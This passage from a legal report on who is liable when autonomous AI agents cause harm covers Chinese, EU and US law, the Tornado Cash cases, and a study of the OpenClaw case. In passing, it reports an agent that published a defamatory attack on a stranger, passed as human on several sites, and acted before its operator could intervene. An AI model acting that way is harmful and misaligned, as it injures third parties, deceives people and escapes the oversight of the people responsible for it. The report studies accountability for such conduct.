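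On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on how courts should decide AI disputes. Article 3 makes fault the basis of liability unless a statute provides for liability without fault or presumes fault. The rule applies to AI in general, not just to software. The law professor Sun Haoliang explains in Legal Daily that physical products such as self-driving cars come under product liability law.

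To decide whether someone was at fault, courts should consider how and where people used the AI, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how much harm it could do. They should also look at what its developers and providers did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. For users, article 3 mentions the ability to foresee and control the damage. An operator who has turned off every approval step has little control over a particular letter, but a court could reasonably treat that loss of control as part of the fault because the operator chose it.

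The opinion does not create new law, but Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, calls it a judicial policy document with significant practical authority. Zhao also notes that under ordinary fault liability, the claimant generally has to prove fault. The court wanted to avoid discouraging innovation while the technology is young. Japan's economy ministry also based its April 2026 guide to civil liability for AI use on existing law.

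Chinese courts have applied a fault test to AI companies. In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court found that a chatbot provider was not liable for a false answer, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). The company had used the industry's common methods for improving accuracy and warned users about mistakes. In another case, according to People's Court Daily, a court held a provider liable after its AI invented a criminal accusation.

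Article 7 makes a person liable for maliciously prompting a generative AI to produce something unlawful. The provider can also be liable if it does not act promptly after a proper notice from the victim, which must include preliminary evidence and the victim's real identity. The article suits an operator who orders an attack better than one who gives vague instructions and does not look at the result. The general test in article 3 would matter more for the second kind of operator.

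A victim may care more about getting a post removed quickly than about damages. The opinion also covers injunctions that protect personality rights such as reputation and privacy. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University argues that these injunctions are the best remedy, because an ordinary lawsuit often ends after the harm has occurred. A court could presumably issue one against the site hosting the post while the operator is still unknown.

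### Authors under the new EU product liability rules

Developers of agent frameworks rarely know the operator or the victim. OpenClaw's MIT licence disclaims all liability, but a disclaimer can at most bind people who accept the licence, and Shambaugh did not agree to anything by rejecting the agent's code. A stranger could therefore sue the developers in principle, but would find it hard to prove that publishing a general-purpose tool was negligent.

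Product liability does not require proof of negligence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including software used over the internet. The claimant must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

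The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gives away a fork is exempt. Under its recitals, supply by a non-profit organisation is not normally commercial either, which should protect the OpenClaw Foundation unless it starts selling the software. Supply is commercial if the supplier provides the software in exchange for a price, or for personal data that it uses for more than security, compatibility or interoperability.

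This exemption does not cover a company that builds a commercial product on OpenClaw. If a flaw in the free code makes the product defective, the company is liable for the damage, not the volunteer who wrote the code. This seems fair, since the company earns money from the product and can test it before selling it.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction of data, but not property or data that people use exclusively for professional purposes. A family could claim for photographs that a defective agent deleted, but a company could not claim for its accounts. The directive does not cover damage to reputation, so Shambaugh could not have used it even against a large manufacturer. The directive also does not make a private operator liable for simply using a product.

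The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to help victims bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. For private, non-professional users, the presumption would have applied only if they interfered with the system's operation or failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving such claims mostly to national law.

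Under China's new opinion, courts may also find authors not liable for what others do with their code if they give away modules for developing AI software and openly explain the modules' functions and security risks. According to Yicai, the drafters reasoned that such authors do not profit and usually cannot control later use. OpenClaw's frank security documentation would help its authors meet the disclosure condition. But the clause is in the opinion's section on intellectual property, as People's Court Daily notes, so it may not cover defamation claims. A court would also have to decide whether a complete framework counts as a code module.

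### What happened to Tornado Cash and its developers

Tornado Cash is the closest modern test of whether authorities can act against code that runs without its authors. To hide where a payment came from, a user puts a fixed amount into a shared pool and receives a secret code. She can later withdraw the same amount to a new address by proving mathematically that she made one of the deposits, without revealing which. The pools run on smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain. In 2020 the developers gave up the ability to change the main contracts, so nobody could switch them off.

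The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, making it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later found that use fell sharply but did not stop, as one would expect if most customers obeyed the law and the contracts kept working for everyone else.

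In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, six users of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash challenged the Treasury's sanctions on it, and a federal appeals court ruled in their favour in November 2024. The law allowed the Treasury to block the property of foreign persons and organisations, but the court held that an unchangeable smart contract is not property, because nobody can own it or keep others from using it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The ruling would not help an OpenClaw operator much, because one person controls a copy of the program on a laptop and can turn it off.

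The developers could not rely on the same argument, because the prosecutions concerned their own conduct. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. It rejected the argument that he had merely written a tool, because he and his colleagues had designed the system and done too little to prevent its criminal use. He appealed, and in February 2025 he left detention with an electronic tag to prepare his case.

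In New York, prosecutors charged another developer, Roman Storm, with three counts of conspiracy. They argued that he and his partners ran a website that made the contracts easy to use, profited from the service and knew that hackers were using it to launder money. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the other two counts, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors sought a second trial on the two undecided counts.

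These cases do not make it a crime to publish an agent framework. A programmer who uploads a fork and has no further involvement has done much less than Storm or Pertsev. The risk would be greater for someone who ran a website for the fork, charged a fee, read reports that most customers used it for fraud and changed nothing. In the Winny case, Japan's Supreme Court similarly asked what the author knew about widespread misuse. The Chinese criminal law scholar Zhou Guangquan puts more weight on control, arguing that criminal negligence involving AI depends on whether a system's designers or makers could effectively manage its risks.

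None of the prosecutions changed the contracts, and they could not shut them down the way a court order shut down Napster. They may have deterred other developers, including some with no criminal purpose.

### Twenty questions about who is accountable

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries. They drew up 20 conditions from 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and turned each into a question. They applied these questions to OpenClaw, using its documentation, Shambaugh's account and a security analysis.

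They found 17 of the 20 conditions. For example, no particular person in the project answered for harm, the agent published its attack faster than anyone could intervene, and it passed as human on several sites. The three they did not detect were people deferring to the AI's judgement, people claiming that the system was too complex to govern, and commercial pressure to neglect accountability. Their most useful observation is that the public could see the agent, with its name and blog, but not the person behind it, which is the reverse of the usual situation.

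The total of 17 is less informative, because some questions, such as whether the AI is a natural person, would have the same answer for every AI system. The finding that nobody was designated as the project's owner predates the OpenClaw Foundation. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one case and that OpenClaw's unusual autonomy may have raised the number. The matplotlib incident also fits their idea of impossible accountability poorly. A court could have ordered the human operator to pay, but Shambaugh did not have the operator's name.

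### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Nguyen and colleagues suggest strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, where nobody can meaningfully answer for an AI system's conduct. One of their interviewees compared an AI to a dog, whose owner pays if it bites someone. German law works roughly like this for pets, and several German states also require dog owners to have liability insurance.

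In 2020 the European Parliament similarly proposed making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and requiring them to carry insurance. Compensation would have been capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some other losses. Operators of other systems would have remained liable only if they were at fault. A personal agent would probably not have counted as high-risk, so the proposal might not have helped Shambaugh.

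The case for strict liability is strong where an agent's actions affect strangers, because the operator gets the benefits while the strangers bear the risk. An operator who had to pay for every mistake would have a reason to read the agent's letters before it sends them. The Chinese court's concern about discouraging innovation matters less for a hobbyist running an agent than for a company developing a new model, though hobbyists also find new uses for technology.

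Strict liability would remove only the need to prove fault. The victim would still have to find the operator and show that the agent caused the harm, and could collect damages only if the operator had money. In the United States, strict liability would also conflict with the First Amendment in many defamation cases, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault.

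Compulsory insurance would help pay compensation. It works for cars because each one has a registration number and the police can check whether it is insured. Agents have no such number, and the operators most likely to cause harm would be the least likely to buy a policy. Insurers would also struggle to set a price without knowing how often agents cause harm. Some are already withdrawing cover, and Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business policies from January 2026.

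EU countries have funds that compensate people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. A similar fund, financed by model suppliers and cloud hosts, could compensate victims of agents whose operators cannot be found. It would attract fraud, since anyone could write an attack on themselves and blame an unknown agent. The motor funds have the same problem and often refuse claims for property damage when the driver is unidentified.

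A legislature could adopt a narrower, more practical rule that presumes fault when an agent publishes something or contacts strangers without a person's approval. The operator could rebut the presumption by producing records and showing reasonable precautions. The rule would not affect a student whose agent only sorts her own mail. Other operators would have a reason to keep their logs, which at present can only be used against them in court.

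### The three setups in a lawsuit

The operator's legal responsibility is much the same in all three setups, but the setups differ in how easily a victim can find the operator and whether a company might also pay.

| Setup | Best way to find the operator | Who else might be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | The cloud host's customer records | A company that sells the agent, if a defect causes injury or damages private property or data |
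| API | The model supplier's account and payment records | The model supplier in limited cases, such as ignoring a proper notice in China |
| Fully local | The mail, social media or GitHub account that the agent used | Probably nobody |

When an agent runs on a hosted server, the victim must first identify the host, perhaps from the IP address the agent used. A court can then order the host to identify its customer and preserve the server before anyone deletes the evidence. A company that sells a ready-made agent is also a better defendant to sue than a student, because it has money and probably insurance.

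The matplotlib operator's precautions show how the API setup can hinder a search. Each supplier may have kept some of the agent's requests, but a claimant would need several court orders, possibly from different countries, to put them together. Suppliers also delete most records after a time, so the records could be gone before a claimant gets those orders.

If an agent runs entirely on the operator's computer, the only complete record of what it did is stored there. A court can order the operator to hand over the record, and can draw unfavourable conclusions if the operator destroys it after learning of the claim. But if the agent published its attack through a disposable account and a VPN, the victim may never learn whom to sue.
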